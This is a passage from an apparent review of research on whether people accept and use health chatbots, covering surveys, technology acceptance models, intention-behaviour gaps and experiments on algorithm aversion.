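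The samples differed much more. Respondents in the long-term illness survey had a median age of 63, and almost half had type 2 diabetes. Many probably had years of experience with their condition and a doctor or nurse who knew their case. A chatbot is less useful to them than to someone who wants a quick answer about an unfamiliar symptom. Unfamiliarity with chatbots is a less convincing explanation, since 94% of the 2019 respondents had never heard of a health chatbot and most were willing to use one anyway. Separating the effects properly would require asking both groups the same questions.

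The clinic study differs from both in its wording. It described the chatbot as "an automated web-chat with a computer or a bot (not an actual human)" and presented it alongside two services staffed by people. Its patients had also already chosen to come to a clinic. Webchat had been available there since April 2017, but the video service and the chatbot did not yet exist, so familiarity may explain some of the preference for webchat.

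Most of these patients were willing to use other digital services. Nearly all (96%) would use a website for sexual health information, and 83% would enter their symptoms into an online form. They seem to have objected to holding a conversation with a machine, the feature that distinguishes a chatbot from a website. Pew's finding that most Americans use health websites fits with this.

### Which tasks people would give to a chatbot

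In the 2019 survey, 78% of respondents said they would use a chatbot for general health information, 78% to book an appointment and 80% to find local services. They considered chatbots less suitable for test results or specialist advice.

Wu and colleagues asked respondents to choose between a bot and a real person for six tasks, with "don't mind" as a third option.

| Task | Prefer a person | Don't mind | Prefer a bot |
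|---|---|---|---|
| Talking about general health | 81% | 16% | 3% |
| Talking about mental health | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Talking about sleep | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| Talking about nutrition | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| Preliminary analysis | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| Collecting symptoms | 46% | 44% | 11% |

Few people preferred a chatbot for any task, but the share who would at least accept one ranged from 19% for talking about general health to 54% for collecting symptoms. Symptom checkers also assess symptoms, which people were more reluctant to have a chatbot do.

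Willingness to use a chatbot also depends on how serious the problem is. Clinic patients who thought they had symptoms of a sexually transmitted infection were less willing to use one than other patients. Miles, West and Nadarzynski found in *Health chatbots acceptability moderated by perceived stigma and severity* (2021) that people accepted chatbots least for severe problems. A chatbot that specialises in assessing symptoms therefore offers help with something people would rather discuss with a human.

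People show the same reluctance toward general-purpose chatbots. In *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis*, 59.1% of respondents were likely to use ChatGPT for information about medicines, but only 29.9% were likely to use it to diagnose themselves. General-purpose chatbots may have an advantage because people who would never ask them for a diagnosis can still ask them about other things.

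Willingness to use a health chatbot also depends on where people would use it. *Acceptance of Medical History-Taking Supported by Artificial Intelligence and Chatbots* (Haug, Currle and Weber, 2026) reports a representative two-wave survey in Germany about chatbots that collect a patient's medical history. People rated them positively overall, but in both waves they were less keen on using one at home than on site. One possible reason is that staff on site can help or correct a mistake. If so, results from waiting rooms will tend to overstate how many people would use a chatbot alone at home.

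The results on mental health are less clear. Most respondents with long-term illnesses wanted to discuss it with a person, yet 40% would like a chatbot to understand their stress and emotions, rising to 50% among those with long COVID. Some may want a chatbot to notice when they are stressed but not to replace a therapist.

### Trust, accuracy and who stands behind the advice

In both surveys that measured trust, people with more trust were more willing to use health chatbots. Wu and colleagues used a regression to estimate how strongly each of eight characteristics predicted likelihood of use, holding the others constant. Trust in a health chatbot was the strongest predictor (a standardised coefficient of 0.26), followed by comfort with reporting symptoms to it (0.23), frequency of looking up health information online (0.20) and familiarity with AI chatbots (0.17). A coefficient of 0.26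 means that people one standard deviation higher in trust scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in likelihood of use. Together, the eight characteristics explained 39% of the variation in likelihood of use.

This doesn't show that raising trust would raise use. The researchers measured both at the same time, and people who already want to use a chatbot may be more inclined to trust it. Being comfortable reporting symptoms to a chatbot is also close to being willing to use one.

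For *Integrating AI-Powered Chatbots Into Patient Education* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues interviewed 29 patients, 17 family caregivers and 14 nurses in China's Shandong province in 2025. Most of the patients (22) and caregivers (12) had already used AI chatbots. They supported using chatbots to explain illnesses and care, provided the answers became more accurate and better suited to the individual patient. Several said the answers were too general, and used them to prepare for or follow up on conversations with staff.

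The nurses thought chatbots suited low-risk subjects such as diet and exercise, and patients who had gone home and had no professional to ask. They worried that people without medical knowledge would misread the answers. One nurse said cancer patients searched "randomly" and became more uncertain about their disease. Some patients expected disapproval, so they didn't tell staff that they had consulted a chatbot.

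A few patients trusted chatbots more than their local clinics. One argued that AI collects authoritative opinions, while doctors in county hospitals see fewer cases. People compare chatbots with the care they can get, so a survey of people with good access to specialists may underestimate acceptance among people with less access.

All three groups in Shandong also wanted chatbots made specifically for health, with oversight from the government or professional bodies. This is evidence against the idea that people use general-purpose chatbots because they dislike specialised ones, since people who had used AI chatbots were asking for a dedicated version. In the British project *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, some participants wanted one chatbot for all of sexual and reproductive health, while others wanted separate ones for subjects such as contraception and vaccination, which they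 expected to be more accurate.

The survey by Miles and colleagues suggests that official backing would persuade some people to use a voice assistant for healthcare. While 58.7% said they would probably or definitely use one for health in general, 71.2% said they would use one if the NHS endorsed it. In their table, 98 people (21% of the sample) were unwilling in general but said yes to an NHS-endorsed assistant, while 39 were willing in general but did not say yes to the endorsed one.

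The researchers also report an odds ratio of 6.04 for NHS endorsement and write that endorsement "markedly increased willingness". The ratio shows that people who said yes to an endorsed assistant were also more willing in general than people who didn't, so it does not measure the effect of endorsement. The difference of 12.5 percentage points is a better estimate of that effect, though still a rough one, since the two questions offered different answer options.

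### Privacy and empathy

People often raise privacy concerns about health chatbots, but it is less clear that these concerns stop them from using one. About half of the clinic patients were concerned about the security of stored medical information and the privacy of digital channels. Healthcare in Europe reports that patients who encountered a chatbot for booking screening appointments worried about data security and impersonation. Many were suspicious because the chatbot had invited them to chat as if it were a real person.

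Yet in the long-term illness survey, people who worried about privacy were about as likely to expect to use a chatbot as people who didn't, once the researchers accounted for trust and the other characteristics. Privacy concerns might work partly by reducing trust, in which case their effect would appear in the regression as an effect of trust. People with the strongest privacy concerns may also have ignored a Facebook advertisement for a survey about chatbots.

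The evidence on empathy is also mixed. Participants in the 2019 interviews doubted that a chatbot could empathise, and a patient in Shandong said that AI "simply cannot replace" emotional care. Another patient there pointed out that staff are sometimes in a bad mood, while a chatbot always answers. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbots for Promoting Health Behavioral Changes* (Aggarwal, Tam and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies and found three in which users valued being able to talk to a chatbot without being judged. Users of one of these chatbots raised intimate subjects, such as sexuality, that they could not bring up with their doctor.

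Although a chatbot's lack of human feeling attracts people in some situations, it puts them off in others, where making it look human might help. Miles and colleagues also asked about "digital AI humans", animated figures that imitate a person's appearance and behaviour. Respondents who considered face-to-face contact with doctors important had more favourable attitudes to these figures than those who didn't. However, only 70% of respondents said they had heard of them, and most had probably never consulted one about their health.

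### Age and other characteristics

Age strongly predicts use in the population surveys, but its relationship with willingness is inconsistent. Clinic patients under 25 were more willing than older ones to use video and webchat, but no more willing to use chatbots. Wu and colleagues found a weak tendency for willingness to fall with age, but it was not statistically significant. In the 2025 voice assistant survey, 49% of the youngest group were willing, compared with 66% of people aged 26 to 35 and 61% of those over 35, but these differences were not statistically significant either. Haug and colleagues found that age mattered little in Germany.

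Two of these samples cover too narrow a range of ages to settle the matter. Three-quarters of the people with long-term illnesses who gave their age were 55 or over. In the voice assistant survey, only 86 of the 471 people who gave their age were over 35. The German survey is more convincing because it represented the whole population.

If age affects use more than it affects willingness, older people may face practical obstacles. Patients and nurses in Shandong described older adults who struggled with smartphones or could not phrase a question that a chatbot would answer well. One patient was learning to use the technology anyway, to avoid depending on their children. Older people may also be less likely to have heard of the tools, as in Germany.

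The findings on gender are inconsistent. Women were slightly more willing than men in the long-term illness survey, but less willing in the voice assistant survey (54% against 63%). The voice assistant survey also found large differences by ethnicity and education. Willingness was 44% among people from ethnic minorities and 64% among white respondents. It was 33% among people with no qualifications beyond the exams taken at 16 and 63% among graduates, though the 33% is imprecise because that group had only 58 people.

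### Who answered the questions

Apart from the German survey, these studies relied on people who were easy to reach. Miles and colleagues recruited through a university's student portal and Facebook groups such as "London Students", offered course credits and a prize draw, and asked participants to pass the survey on. The 2019 survey also recruited online. Both methods over-represent people who are comfortable with technology, which probably raised the figures.

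The survey at the Hampshire clinics could have overstated or understated patients' willingness to use a chatbot. The researchers approached patients at registration, so they reached people who would never click on a survey link but missed anyone who had avoided the clinic out of embarrassment. Those people might have been the keenest on a chatbot. The researchers printed about 600 questionnaires and got 257 back, but didn't record how many patients declined.

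The 888 people in the long-term illness sample had clicked on an advertisement, and many quit the survey partway. Between 32% and 34% did not answer the questions comparing a bot with a person. Those who quit were probably less interested in chatbots, so the 30% may well be too high for people with long-term illnesses in general.

Even a willingness rate of 30% is about four times the share of Germans who had ever used a symptom checker, so reluctance probably explains only part of the low use in Germany. None of these researchers checked a year later how many of the willing respondents had used a chatbot.

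### After people have tried one

Reviews that combine many studies do not necessarily give a firmer figure, because they mix very different measurements. Chew and Achananuparp report that in every study that measured acceptance, more than half of participants accepted AI in health care, "albeit only for minor conditions". Of their 26 studies, only eight measured acceptance, only five concerned chatbots, and ten surveyed staff from health care, government or technology rather than patients or the public. The remark about minor conditions is based on the 2019 study alone.

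The review by Aggarwal and colleagues is more relevant to experience, because its 15 studies tested chatbots that people used to exercise more, stop smoking or take their medicines. It concludes that the overall rate of satisfaction, including the wish to use the chatbot in future, was below 50%. Four studies lie behind this conclusion:

- Of 116 inactive adults in Australia, about a quarter liked the messages from an exercise chatbot, and a third wanted to use it in future.
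- Fifty-five smokers in Japan liked their chatbot's advice about a third of the time.
- In a trial with 122 people, satisfaction with a diet and exercise chatbot was above average, but the desire to continue with it was below average.
- In a study of 958 breast cancer patients in France, 94% of users were satisfied with a chatbot that answered questions and reminded them to take their medicines.

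The "below 50%" figure is therefore a judgement based on a few studies that asked different questions. The French study had more participants than the other three combined, so an average weighted by participants could be well above 50%. The poor Australian result was also partly due to technical faults, since 82% of participants reported problems and many had stopped receiving messages. The participants still recorded more steps than before. The study had no control group, so the chatbot may not have caused the increase, but people can evidently dislike a chatbot and still do what it recommends.

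The length of the trial may explain why these results look worse than those for Ada, which 88% of London patients said they would use again after trying it once in a waiting room. Most of the programmes in the review lasted for months, long enough for the messages to become repetitive. Aggarwal and colleagues found strong evidence that people used the chatbots less over time. In the French study, the share of users who sent at least one message a month fell from 72% in the second month to 31% in the eighth, and the 94% satisfaction may come mostly from those who stayed.

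## Models that predict use from attitudes, and their limits

Since the 1980s, when managers and professionals were resisting much of the new office software, researchers have used questionnaires to try to predict who will use a technology. The models they developed are now the most common theories in digital health research, and they explain much of the variation in people's stated intentions to use a technology. Predicting whether people then use it has been harder, and forecasting how many will use it has been harder still.

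### The technology acceptance model and UTAUT

Davis (1985) proposed the technology acceptance model (TAM) in his MIT doctoral thesis, *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems*. The model starts from two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how far someone believes a system would improve their performance at work. Perceived ease of use is how far they believe using it would be free of effort. In the model, both beliefs improve a person's attitude to the system, which strengthens their intention to use it, and this intention leads to use.

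*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) compared how strongly the two beliefs in its title correlate with use. Perceived ease of use had a correlation of 0.45 with people's current use in one study and 0.59 with their predicted future use in another. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Perceived usefulness had a stronger correlation in both studies. Davis suggested that ease of use may matter mainly because it makes a program seem more useful.

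*User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) merged the eight prominent models of this kind into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT), which has four inputs. Performance expectancy and effort expectancy closely match Davis's two beliefs. Social influence is how far a person thinks people who matter to them want them to use the system. Facilitating conditions are the practical support available, such as a suitable device, an internet connection and someone to ask for help.

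In simplified form, UTAUT consists of two equations:

I = β₁P + β₂E + β₃S + e

U = γ₁I + γ₂F + u

- I is a person's intention to use the system, and U is their actual use.
- P is performance expectancy, E is effort expectancy (scored so that higher means easier), S is social influence and F is facilitating conditions.
- The β and γ terms are weights, which show how strongly each input is related to the result.
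- The errors, e and u, cover everything the inputs don't explain.

In the full theory, the weights also vary with age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary. A 2012 version for consumers, UTAUT2, dropped voluntariness and added enjoyment, value for money and habit.

To estimate the weights, researchers ask people to rate several statements about each belief, often from 1 to 7, and combine the ratings into a score for that belief. They usually standardise the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A regression then finds the weights that minimise the sum of the squared differences between people's stated intentions and the equation's predictions. Many studies use structural equation modelling, which also estimates how well the statements measure each belief.

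Researchers judge a model's fit by R², the share of the variation in intention or use that the model explains. Wutz, Hermes and colleagues (2023) report in *Factors Influencing the Acceptability, Acceptance, and Adoption of Conversational Agents* that UTAUT explains about 70% of the variation in employees' intentions and up to 50% of the variation in their use. The earlier models explained 17% to 53% of the variation in intentions.

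### How well the models fit health chatbots

Wutz and colleagues reviewed 76 studies, published between 2005 and 2021, of health chatbots, voice assistants and animated characters. Of these, 73 covered patients. They sorted the reasons for accepting or rejecting these tools under the headings of UTAUT and UTAUT2, and added headings for reasons that fitted neither model.

| Factor | Where it appears in the models | Patient studies reporting it (of 73) |
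|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | UTAUT | 68 |
| Effort expectancy | UTAUT | 60 |
| Human-like qualities, such as empathy | Absent | 49 |
| Trust in the technology or its provider | Absent | 36 |
| User characteristics, such as age and experience | Partly, as influences on the weights | 29 |
| Perceived risk to privacy or safety | Absent | 23 |
| Enjoyment | UTAUT2 | 21 |
| A working relationship like that with a therapist | Absent | 20 |
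| Facilitating conditions | UTAUT | 18 |
| Type and severity of the health problem | Absent | 14 |
| Social influence | UTAUT | 8 |
| Value for money | UTAUT2 | 7 |
| Habit | UTAUT2 | 1 |

The two beliefs from TAM are the most common factors, but several factors missing from the models are also common. These matter less for software like a word processor, which doesn't need to show empathy and whose mistakes rarely endanger anyone's health. Some of the missing factors may still affect intention through beliefs the models already include, since a chatbot that people don't trust will seem less useful to them. Wutz and colleagues found studies in which trust affected performance expectancy.

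The review counts how often a factor came up, which doesn't measure how strongly it affected people. Only eight of the 76 studies used an established acceptance model, so the review tests UTAUT's list of factors more than its equations. Most of the 76 were pilot studies lasting two to four weeks, and only 14 tested a chatbot in real-world conditions.

Wutz and colleagues concluded in their review that acceptability, acceptance and adoption were high overall. This is hard to reconcile with the German surveys, in which fewer than one person in ten had used a symptom checker. But none of the 76 studies in the review defined the three terms, and Wutz and colleagues could not separate them. They could therefore have counted liking a chatbot in a laboratory and using one at home as evidence for the same conclusion.

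### Well-being chatbots in China

*A New Research Model for Artificial Intelligence–Based Well-Being Chatbot Engagement* (Yang, 2024) measured both intention and use among 256 adults in China who had all used a chatbot for their mental health. They answered a questionnaire on social media between May and October 2023. Yang considered TAM and UTAUT too general for a program that users may treat as a friend, and combined two other theories with a measure of trust.

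Three factors had a statistically significant link to intention to use the chatbot: feelings about using it (a standardised weight of 0.20), the influence of other people (0.18) and how well it fitted the person's life (0.15). The belief that it was better than the alternatives, which is close to perceived usefulness, did not. Use was related to intention (0.46), trust (0.25) and habit (0.15), while practical support had a weight of almost exactly zero. The model explained 63% of the variation in intention and 74% in use.

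The second figure is very high, but the study measured "use" by asking people whether they agreed with statements about their own behaviour, in the same questionnaire that asked about their intentions. People who like to appear consistent would answer both sets of questions similarly. Yang ran two statistical checks for this kind of bias and found little, but still recommends that future studies collect real usage data. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* (1996) had already used actual usage of an e-mail system instead of self-reports.

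The sample also leaves out anyone who had never tried a chatbot, so the study can't show why people start using them. Practical support may have had no effect because the participants were 31 years old on average, 91% had a degree, and all of them had already found and opened a chatbot.

### Willingness to use ChatGPT for self-diagnosis

Shahsavar and Choudhury (2023), in *User Intentions to Use ChatGPT for Self-Diagnosis and Health-Related Purposes*, surveyed 607 people in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release. Of these, 476 (78.4%) were willing to use it for self-diagnosis. The survey company recruited only people who already used ChatGPT at least once a month, so the figure does not describe the general public.

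The researchers measured willingness with a single statement, "I am willing to use ChatGPT for self-diagnosis purposes", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They left out a neutral option to make people take a position. The later Saudi survey, *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis*, included a middle answer, which 24.4% chose, while 29.9% were likely to use ChatGPT to diagnose themselves. Even if everyone who chose the middle answer had said yes, the total would have been only 54%. The rest of the gap between the two surveys probably reflects who took part, since a third of the Saudi sample had never used ChatGPT for health, and the difference in wording between "willing" and "likely".

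Shahsavar and Choudhury took only performance expectancy from UTAUT. In their model, people who expect more from ChatGPT (weight 0.55) and who think its benefits outweigh its risks (0.25) see it as a better aid to decisions. People who see it as a better aid are, in turn, more willing to use it for self-diagnosis (0.57). The indirect effect of performance expectancy on willingness is the product of the two weights along that path, 0.547 × 0.565, or about 0.31.

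The model reportedly explained 38% of the variation in willingness. That doesn't quite match the published weights, because a single predictor with a standardised weight of 0.565 would explain 32% (0.565 squared). Either figure leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the model predicts only willingness, not use. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding The Concerns and Choices of The Public*, criticised the survey for asking only whether people were willing. Wang and colleagues found that research on chatbots for self-diagnosis also relied largely on intentions rather than observed behaviour.

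### From intention to behaviour

Psychologists have long studied whether people act on their intentions, such as to exercise or attend cancer screening. *Intention–Behavior Relations* (Sheeran, 2002) pooled ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour. Many people who intended to act did not, but few acted without intending to.

A correlation of 0.5 between people's intentions and their later chatbot use means that intentions explain 25% of the variation in use (0.5 squared). If a researcher used intentions to predict how often each person would use a chatbot next year, the typical error would be only about 13% smaller than if the researcher guessed the average for everyone, because the remaining spread is √0.75, or about 0.87, of the original.

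Some of the unexplained variation is measurement error, and some comes from people forgetting or changing their minds. People may also intend to use a symptom checker but then stay healthy all year.

A correlation also doesn't show that raising people's intentions would change their behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, gathered 47 experimental tests that raised one group's intentions above a control group's. On average, a rise of 0.66 standard deviations in intention produced a rise of 0.36 standard deviations in behaviour. If health chatbots follow the same pattern, a campaign to promote them would raise use by only about half as much as it raised people's intentions to use them.

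Software seems to show a similar gap. In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989) asked 107 people, after a one-hour introduction to a word processor, whether they intended to use it. These intentions had a correlation of 0.35 with use 14 weeks later, accounting for 12% of the variation in use. Intentions measured at the end of the 14 weeks had a correlation of 0.63 with use, accounting for 40% of the variation. By then people knew the program and were no longer predicting their use months ahead.

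### Why surveys before 2022 could not forecast uptake

In the 2019 British survey, 67% of respondents expected to use a health chatbot within a year, but few had heard of one before. They knew less about the product than the word processor users, who had tried the program for an hour and whose intentions still only weakly predicted their later use. Survey respondents had to imagine a health chatbot, and some may have pictured something much better or worse than what was available.

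Scripted answers limited the earlier chatbots. Many patients in the studies that Wutz and colleagues reviewed also thought the technology couldn't handle complex problems, and 21 of the 73 patient studies reported technical faults. The product then changed, so someone who gave such a chatbot a low score for usefulness in 2019 may have judged it correctly and still found ChatGPT useful four years later. In the equations, the weights could have stayed the same while P and E rose to values that no survey from 2019 could have measured.

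Models of individual attitudes also leave out how a product reaches people. This gap is understandable in research on office software, because an employer typically buys the program, installs it and tells the staff about it, but nobody does this for the users of an independent symptom checker. Facilitating conditions cover whether people have a phone and an internet connection, but not whether they have heard of the chatbot. Most Germans in the 2022 survey had not heard of symptom checkers, so even a perfect model of attitudes would have overestimated use if it assumed that everyone knew about them.

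Two findings in the review by Wutz and colleagues fit this explanation. Several studies found that older patients used health chatbots more than younger ones, perhaps because the researchers supplied the chatbot. Population surveys show the reverse pattern. The only study to report an effect of habit found that patients would use chatbots for health if they were accustomed to using them in other parts of their lives. Few people had that habit before 2022, and a survey about health chatbots alone would not have shown that it was about to spread.

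### Ranking people by likelihood of use

Defenders of the models can reply that they were built to explain differences between people, which doesn't require forecasting total use. A correlation of 0.5 is quite useful for this. If intention and use both follow a bell curve, then in a randomly chosen pair of people, the one with the stronger intention will be the heavier user about two times in three. A clinic could rank patients by intention to decide which to offer a chatbot first and which would need more help using it.

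The Saudi survey of 735 adults supports this defence, because it asked about past use as well as attitudes. Its perception score, which runs from 7 to 35, combines answers about how useful and effective people find ChatGPT. Each extra point was associated with 1.19 times the odds of having used ChatGPT for health, after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. A person scoring one standard deviation (6.4 points) higher therefore had about three times the odds. Knowledge of ChatGPT's limitations had no detectable association with use.

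Part of this relationship is circular, because one of the seven statements in the perception score is "I have successfully obtained useful health or medication information from ChatGPT in the past". People who have never used ChatGPT for health can't truthfully agree with that. Good experiences may also have improved users' opinions. A stronger test would measure attitudes first and check usage records later, as *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* partly did by following people for 14 weeks.

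Even an accurate ranking does not show how many people use the product. Standardised scores average zero in every sample, whether 6% or 60% of its members use the product. If use rose tenfold and the keenest people remained the heaviest users, the weights could stay the same. A forecast of uptake would also need an estimate of average use, which depends on how many people have heard of the product, can get it and have a reason to open it.

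## Experiments on when people accept medical advice from a machine

Surveys can show that people who trust chatbots are more willing to use them, but not whether the trust comes first. Vignette experiments are better suited to identifying causes. Researchers ask people to judge a described situation and vary its details, so they can trace a consistent difference in the answers to the detail that changed. Some researchers have varied the health problem, and others the supposed source of the advice. Most of these situations are imaginary, so the experiments measure acceptability and rarely adoption.

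### Severe and embarrassing problems

Miles and colleagues (2021) tested how the severity and stigma of a health problem affect people's willingness to consult a chatbot about it. They recruited UK adults through Facebook advertisements in May and June 2019 and showed them a video explaining health chatbots. Participants then read descriptions of 12 health problems, three for each combination of high or low severity and high or low stigma. The problems included coughing up blood, probable head lice, and severe depression with suicidal thoughts. For each problem, participants rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to use a chatbot, a GP, or both together to find out what was wrong and get a treatment recommendation.

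Of the 237 people who completed the study, 73% were women, 65% were 45 or older, and 59% had not known about chatbots before. Many answers were missing. Miles and colleagues suggest that some participants didn't understand chatbots well or didn't want to answer hypothetical questions. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests, the main analysis covered only about 193 people.

| Health problem | GP | GP with chatbot | Chatbot alone | GP's lead over chatbot |
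|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, less stigma | 4.65 | 3.43 | 2.51 | 2.14 |
| Severe, more stigma | 4.20 | 3.44 | 2.85 | 1.35 |
| Mild, less stigma | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.52 | −0.01 |
| Mild, more stigma | 3.51 | 3.41 | 3.44 | 0.07 |

On average, GPs scored 3.96, the combination 3.43 and chatbots 3.08. But people were as willing to consult a chatbot as a GP about a mild problem, and much less willing when the problem was severe.

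For severe problems, the stigma of an embarrassing condition reduced people's preference for a GP over a chatbot from 2.14 points to 1.35, which was still a large gap. People became more willing to use a chatbot (up 0.34) and less willing to see a GP (down 0.45). For mild problems, stigma made almost no difference.

Even for severe problems, some of the apparent effect of stigma could come from other differences between the problems, because each group contained only three. Someone who coughs up blood, for example, needs a physical examination and tests, which no chatbot can provide, whereas talking is a large part of how a GP assesses depression.

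A misprint in the paper by Miles and colleagues makes stigma look more important than severity. The paper reports effect sizes of 0.65 for stigma and 0.38 for severity, measured as partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain. But the reported test statistic for stigma, F(2, 372) = 12.99, gives an effect size of 2 × 12.99 / (2 × 12.99 + 372), or 0.065. By this measure, severity had about six times as large an effect as stigma on how people rated the three options.

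Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for health*, tested sensitive topics on a larger and more representative sample. In September 2025 they surveyed 1,388 adults from a Dutch panel of households drawn at random from the population register. Each participant imagined having either two physical or two psychological conditions, one more sensitive to discuss than the other. In one scenario, a person with anaemia asks an AI chatbot the questions they still have after seeing a doctor. In another, a person with an eating disorder asks a chatbot to summarise a long letter from a psychologist.

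Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they intended to use the chatbot and how willing they were to share personal information with it, such as medical data. Intention averaged 2.75 for the more sensitive conditions and 2.83 for the less sensitive ones. The difference was statistically significant, but sensitivity explained only 0.1% of the variation in intention. Sensitivity had no detectable effect on willingness to share information, which averaged 2.61. Whether the condition was physical or psychological made no clear difference to either rating.

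Perceived benefits predicted intention far more strongly than the topic did. Their standardised weight was 0.51, compared with −0.16 for perceived risks. But participants rated benefits, risks and intention in the same questionnaire, so these weights have the same weakness as those from acceptance models.

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Most of the stigma effect in the British study came from reluctance to see a GP, which Beets and colleagues did not ask about. Their scenarios used conditions of comparable severity and described people who had already consulted a doctor or psychologist, so the embarrassing conversation was over. Embarrassment may therefore lead some people to avoid a doctor, but neither experiment suggests that it makes a chatbot itself much more attractive.

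### Algorithm aversion and uniqueness neglect

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human advice over equally good or better advice from a machine. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) demonstrated it in experiments on care ranging from stress assessment to heart surgery. Participants were less likely to use a service if a machine provided it, and they would pay more to switch from a machine to a comparable human provider than the reverse.

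Longoni and colleagues propose that people resist medical care from a machine because of uniqueness neglect, the concern that a machine is less able than a person to take account of someone's individual characteristics and circumstances. As support, they report that resistance was stronger among people who considered themselves more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the machine's care as personalised, when the care was for someone else, or when the machine only supported a human's decision.

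The concern is justified for scripted symptom checkers that never ask about a relevant drug, as in the apixaban example. LLMs might ease the concern, but these experiments came out three years before ChatGPT, so they could not test that.

Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same data. They looked at three experiments, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery, in which participants saw how accurate or successful each provider had been. Participants rated their preference on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant indifference and higher scores favoured the second provider. When the second provider was a machine with a better record than the human, average scores ranged from 4.64 to 5.97. Differences in performance had a larger effect on preference (partial eta squared of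 about 0.45 to 0.48) than whether the second provider was human or a machine (0.13 to 0.22).

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject machines. In their view, being a machine counts against a provider, but better performance or a lower price can make up for it. Both sides can accept the finding that people preferred a better machine to a worse human, though less strongly than they preferred a better human to a worse one.

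The reply also includes figures that help show the size of the disadvantage. In one experiment, participants chose repeatedly among providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). The researchers used these choices to estimate utilities, which are scores for how much each feature adds to a provider's appeal. The average utilities were −29.78 for a machine, 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for price. Longoni and colleagues concluded that the type of provider mattered most, accuracy almost as much and price much less.

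That ranking is valid only if the three figures use comparable units, and they probably do not. If the price figure, −2.24, were the effect of a $20 increase, people would have paid about $266 to avoid the machine, which is implausible when no provider cost more than $60. If it is the effect of a $1 increase, they would have paid about $13. If the accuracy figure is likewise the effect of one percentage point, a machine would need to be only 1.1 points more accurate than a human to be equally attractive. Even if it is the effect of three points, an advantage of 3.4 points would be enough.

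Preferences also varied widely among participants. The utility of a machine had a standard deviation of 52.23, so if it followed a bell curve, about 28% of participants would have preferred the machine at equal accuracy and price.

A later meta-analysis suggests that the pattern extends beyond these experiments. It combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, covering medicine and other fields, according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). People tended to prefer AI when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for a personalised decision. Otherwise, they tended to prefer a human. Patients often see a need for personalised medical decisions because they feel that their circumstances matter.

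### The same advice under different labels

An experiment that compares a doctor with a machine may also measure real or imagined differences in the quality of their advice. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) avoided this by showing all participants the same text. They read four short exchanges in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the replies and a doctor had edited them. One group read that a doctor had written the replies, another that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a doctor and AI had worked together.

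The researchers ran this experiment twice, first with 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities and then with 1,230 people representative of the UK in age, gender and ethnicity. They report the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

- In the international study, the AI label lowered ratings of reliability (d = 0.28) and empathy (d = 0.27).
- The UK study had similar results, with d of at least 0.21 for both.
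- UK participants were also less willing to follow the advice when they thought AI had contributed to it (d of at least 0.31).
- The label had no detectable effect in either study on how easy people found the advice to understand.

These effects are small. With a d of 0.28, a random person who saw the doctor label would give a higher reliability rating than a random person who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

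The UK study also tested behaviour on a small scale by letting participants save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. After seeing the doctor label, 19.3% saved it, and 18.5% did so after seeing the AI label. Reis and colleagues found no significant difference, but with 410 people in each group they could have missed a gap of about five percentage points. Saving a link is also a much smaller step than following medical advice. MIT Sloan reports that, across the 163 studies, people were more favourable to AI when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour, so this result may not generalise.

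### Whether a doctor's involvement helps

Longoni and colleagues found that resistance disappeared when a human made the final decision, but Reis and colleagues found that advice from a doctor and AI together did no better than advice from AI alone. The wording may explain the difference, because the joint label in the UK study described a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised and supplemented, which leaves the doctor in a secondary role.

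*Psychological Responses to and Acceptance of Medical AI* (Han, 2026) describes a doctoral experiment on skin cancer screening, modelled on the work of Longoni and colleagues. Participants trusted a human provider most, a human working with AI less, and AI alone least. Their willingness to use the service differed only between the human provider and AI alone.

Other experiments tested how people responded to a doctor who used AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated their willingness to make an appointment. The average was 3.61 when AI was not mentioned, 3.32 even when the doctor used it only for administrative work, and 3.15 when the doctor used it for treatment decisions. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust* reports that Americans trusted doctors most when they explicitly rejected AI for diagnosis.

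Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?* describes a study in which US adults were more likely to choose medical AI if a clinician was present, if it performed better, or if the US Food and Drug Administration had approved it. Involving a doctor thus often seems to improve people's opinion of AI, even though AI seems to lower their opinion of a doctor. But someone who can see a doctor is in a different position from someone deciding whether to use a chatbot at all.

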